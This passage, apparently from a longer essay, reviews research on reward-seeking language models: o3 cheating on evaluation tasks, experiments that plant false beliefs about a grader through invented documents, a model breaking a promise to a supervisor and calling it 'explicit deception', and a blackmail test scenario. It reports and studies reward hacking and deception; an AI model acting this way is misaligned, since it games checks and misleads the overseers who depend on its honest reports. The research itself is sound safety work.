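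Something in the tasks does seem to trigger the cheating. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on the HCAST tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the RE-Bench tasks, and on one of them o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR points out that the model could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which may have prompted it to try exploiting the function. If so, the scoring function acted as a cue, like the running count of passed tests. But seeing the function also made it easier to exploit, and the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder. A cleaner test would be to show the model a scoring function it could not exploit and check whether it still tried.

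On one task, something like this happened by accident. The agent, o3, often assumed that the answers to a programming contest were stored where it could read them, and it wrote code to do so, although there were no answers. Unlike the crack users who search the floor for specks they know are not cocaine, o3 seems to have believed that the answers were there. Its search is evidence of a false belief, perhaps instilled by training, and not of a want that persists once the agent knows the truth.

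As METR notes, a model receives no reward for its score on an evaluation, so its conduct there reflects what it learned earlier. This makes cheating for no reward less surprising. The rats that pressed a lever after it had stopped delivering sugar were also acting on what they had learned earlier.

More recent models still cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The paper's main aim was to find out what goals such models pursue.

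### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, or because it is trying to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking, and they count a model as a reward-seeker to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

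Behavior alone often does not reveal this tendency, just as it does not reveal whether the cellist practices for the music or to avoid her father's disapproval. A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues what its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader.

The researchers gave models false beliefs about what the grader and others preferred by training them further on thousands of invented documents, including style guides, news articles and transcripts of company meetings, written as if the beliefs were true. The beliefs were often implausible, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain way of writing loops. A capable model that was simply told them might disbelieve them, or recognize a test and behave accordingly. In one transcript, GPT-5.5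 did treat a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred. The documents never described how an AI model responded to these preferences, because the model might have imitated a response it read about.

In early trials the documents gave the preference of a single authority, and the results were hard to interpret. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favored a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must favor that style too, and adopted it. The final method therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants style *f* and that users want the opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

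gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* − rate of *f* when users want *f*

The gap can range from 100 points, for a model that always sides with the grader, to −100, for one that always sides with users. The same comparison works with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law in place of the users.

Højmark and colleagues first tested this measure on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time. For instance, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points on one point of style. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader, so small gaps are hard to interpret. The researchers give several possible explanations, including that the original model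 already leaned toward the grader and that this version had learned its role least well.

They then applied the method to four stages of an o3 training run that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew from the early stages to the late ones. Conflicts that did not involve the grader produced little change, so the model had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uneven on the other two.

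Quotation marks and loops are matters of taste, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but its task turned out to be impossible without the tool. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. Others had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

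| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues usually report gaps in log-odds, because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent can't go much lower or higher. The log-odds of a rate *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is about 1.9 for 87 percent and −2.3 for 9 percent. The late gap is about 4.2 and the early gap about 0.7, so the increase is large in both log-odds and percentage points. A second test, in which the model was pressured to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

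The late model broke promises about as often before it had learned anything from the documents, so the 87 percent does not mean that the documents taught it to break them. The large change came in the other condition, where the model became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Watson would not take that as a sign that the model valued honesty, since it is like the assistant that gives honest answers only as long as they earn higher scores.

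### A desire, but whose?

This experiment changed the model's beliefs about the results of its conduct. It did not give the model reasons to think the conduct good or bad, or change a cue, so it matches neither half of the two-way test. But it is good evidence against the explanation that the model broke promises merely out of habit. A mere habit would not fall from 87 percent to 9 percent because of what the model had learned about a grader. The late model's conduct depended on a belief about an outcome, so it was goal-directed in the sense that Hogarth's experiments were designed to detect. On the broad definition, then, the late model desired the grader's approval or something it expected that approval to bring.

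Højmark and colleagues say that their measure cannot distinguish a model that wants approval as an end from one that wants it as a means, for instance to keep training from changing its other aims. If the model wanted approval only as a means, it would want something else for its own sake, and the experiment would not show what. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several related motives just as seriously.

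In one transcript, the late model recalls that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It works out that the grader will run tests and that an honest admission of defeat will fail them. It then makes the promise and breaks it, commenting, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." The model describes the act accurately, but nothing in the passage suggests that it would rather have been moved by something else, so it would also be a mistake to call this an unendorsed want. The model is closer to Frankfurt's wanton addict, or perhaps his willing one, than to the unwilling addict.

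In another transcript, the model names graders and evaluators as its highest priority, above the instructions of users. If that ranking guided the model's conduct generally, the model might even value the grader's approval in Watson's sense. A single sentence is poor evidence for this, and the researchers chose these transcripts because they were striking. On tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late models mentioned graders in about 30 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in about 40 percent, so their reasoning does not fully show what motivated them.

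The results also come from unfinished versions of an old model, and might have been different after safety training. But a test on other models supports the general finding. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained two models to cheat. Højmark and colleagues compared each with its original and found that in gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favor on loop style rose from 33 to 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, which had not learned to cheat as thoroughly, it rose only from 2 to 15. Loop style has nothing to do with cheating, so the training seems to have strengthened a general concern in gpt-oss-120b with what the grader rewards. The Kimi K2.5 result shows that a model can learn to cheat without acquiring much of that concern.

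*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example closer to the cue experiments. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The mention of a grader might have worked as a cue, but it also gave the model information, and the model, unlike a pigeon pecking at a lit piece of plastic, reasoned explicitly from that information to its answer. Researchers could test between these explanations by mentioning the grader and adding that it would not score this answer. If the model still answered 4, a cue would be the better explanation.

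### How training could favor a general want

*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to explain why training might produce a general desire for the grader's approval, even though a model can get high scores through many narrow habits. Suppose an agent trains in a hundred different environments. A trick that works in one of them gets reinforced only there. Reasoning about what the grader wants can raise the score in all hundred, so it may become more common than the tricks even if it is rare at the start.

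In the simplified model, the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to prevail. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the required variety by roughly the same factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

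The o3 results are consistent with this prediction but do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of one run and did not vary how diverse the training was. The argument also favors generality, not reward-seeking in particular. A general concern to do what users want would do as well in training if graders always rewarded it. A concern with the grader has an advantage only where the grader rewards something other than what users want, which sometimes happens because scoring programs are flawed.

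Training can also spread traits that earn nothing. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form it is

change in the trait's average = covariance of reward and trait / average reward

The covariance measures how much the reward and the trait vary together. Suppose a model produces ten answers to a programming problem, and five of them include a remark about the importance of honest work. Four of those five pass the tests, as do two of the other five. Each passing answer gets a reward of 1 and each failing answer gets 0, and the next version of the model produces each kind of answer in proportion to its total reward. The remark will then appear in four out of six answers, or 67 percent, up from 50. The formula gives the same increase, since the covariance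 is 0.1, the average reward is 0.6, and 0.1/0.6 is about 0.17. The remark becomes more common because it happened to accompany code that passed, even though the reward depended only on the tests.

The researchers produced this effect in a very simple simulated learner. They rewarded its actions only for quality, but a trait of those actions was correlated with quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If none of the available actions displayed the trait, training could not change how common it was.

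This adds a possibility to the objection from trained speech: a model might come to praise honesty without anyone having rewarded either honesty or praise of it. People who doubt that a model's professed values are sincere often assume that its trainers rewarded it for professing them. The model's talk about graders might likewise have spread alongside successful code without contributing to the success. Højmark and colleagues' method has an advantage here because it measures whether beliefs about the grader change what the model does. Talk that had no effect on the model's behavior would not produce a gap of 78 points.

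### Weakening an internal state

Højmark and colleagues also summarize Anthropic's reported results for its model Claude Fable 5, which bear on the second half of the two-way test. Anthropic found that the model's internal activity differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that were not, and that this difference became sharper during training. When the researchers weakened the activity that represented the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

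So the representation has some influence on conduct, but it is less clear that it works like the factor κ, which turns "wanting" up or down without changing what a rat has learned. Weakening a representation of the grader might instead deprive the model of information. A student who couldn't remember what an exam covered would do worse on it however much she wanted to pass. Researchers could check by asking the altered model what the grader rewards. If it still answered correctly but no longer acted on the answer, the representation would seem more like motivation. They would also need to ask the model how worthwhile the conduct was, both before and after weakening the representation, since the summary doesn't indicate whether the model's ranking stayed the same.

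Anthropic also found signs of grader awareness in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never brought it up. This finding concerns what the model represents and is little evidence of what it wants, since even a person can notice that someone is watching and not act any differently.

### Models that grade themselves

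In all these experiments, someone other than the model decided what to reward. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) instead had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, score its own answers. The model answered 2,400 prompts, many about its own nature or moral dilemmas. After each answer, it gave itself a score from 0 to 9, with no instructions about what deserved a high score, and training reinforced the answers according to those scores. In half of the 60 runs, the prompt told the model that it was in training and could use the opportunity to shape itself.

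That invites the model to do something like what Frankfurt describes, which is to decide which of its dispositions should prevail. The runs diverged widely, even though all of them began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. If the model had had a settled view about which dispositions should prevail, one would expect the runs to end in similar places. Before training, the model always said that it was Qwen3.5 and always denied having feelings. Afterwards, many versions claimed to be conscious or to have feelings, and a few claimed to be suffering. One called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and another learned to state in its answers that they deserved full marks.

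Chance differences early in a run probably grew because the model scored some way of talking slightly higher and so came to talk that way more. The claims about feelings need particular caution, because many of the trained versions had started to say yes to almost any question, and Zhong had to exclude the worst of these. Although Zhong calls the study a toy project, it shows that a model's approval of its own answers can shape its later conduct without expressing any stable standard. Zhong found that most of the resulting versions described themselves fairly consistently, so a consistent self-description is also weak evidence of valuing.

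### Showing a model only good conduct

Developers often try to give a model good dispositions by example. They collect responses from another model, the teacher, delete those that show an unwanted trait, and train the new model on the rest. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that this often works surprisingly badly. They studied three traits in a version of Google's Gemini: expressing negative emotions, being confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a very contrived test scenario.

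They traced much of the confusion about dates and the blackmail to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's responses with another model's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts altogether did not. Something in the teacher's seemingly harmless responses was apparently enough to pass the trait on, and a different teacher's responses could counteract it. The negative emotions depended less on the teacher.

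A child can pick up a parent's dread of strangers in much the same way, even if the parent never expresses it and would be sorry to pass it on. The blackmail may come from an acculturated attitude of the kind that Watson classed with the appetites, or from no attitude at all, since Engels and Nanda measured the model's conduct but not its priorities. Their results do show that filtering out bad examples is a poor way to find out whether a value can govern conduct, because seeing only good behavior does not give a model a reason to prefer it.

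### Patterns in place of values

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that the usual vocabulary of values and desires may be holding back alignment research, and suggests one that corresponds more closely to how training works. Betley quotes a definition of a cognitive pattern as a "computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions." Particular contexts can activate a pattern. For example, a cleaning robot might have one that makes it grab whatever it has classified as trash when this appears near the center of its view. Training gives some patterns more influence and others less.

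METR's results can be described in these terms. A visible scoring function activates one pattern in o3, which leads to cheating, and a question about the user's intentions activates another, which leads to an honest answer. This description doesn't imply that o3 is torn between the two, and METR has no evidence that it is. It also fits the late version of o3 in the promise experiment, whose pattern takes a belief about the grader as input and produces whatever action the grader is likely to reward.

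The vocabulary of patterns, however, is too general to compete with Watson's. Human values presumably also depend on computations that influence action and are more active in some situations than in others. Watson is concerned with how the patterns are organized. If a model like o3 passed the first half of the two-way test, a researcher who preferred to speak of patterns would have to suppose that the model had a pattern for weighing what is worth doing, and Watson could reasonably call that pattern a valuational system.
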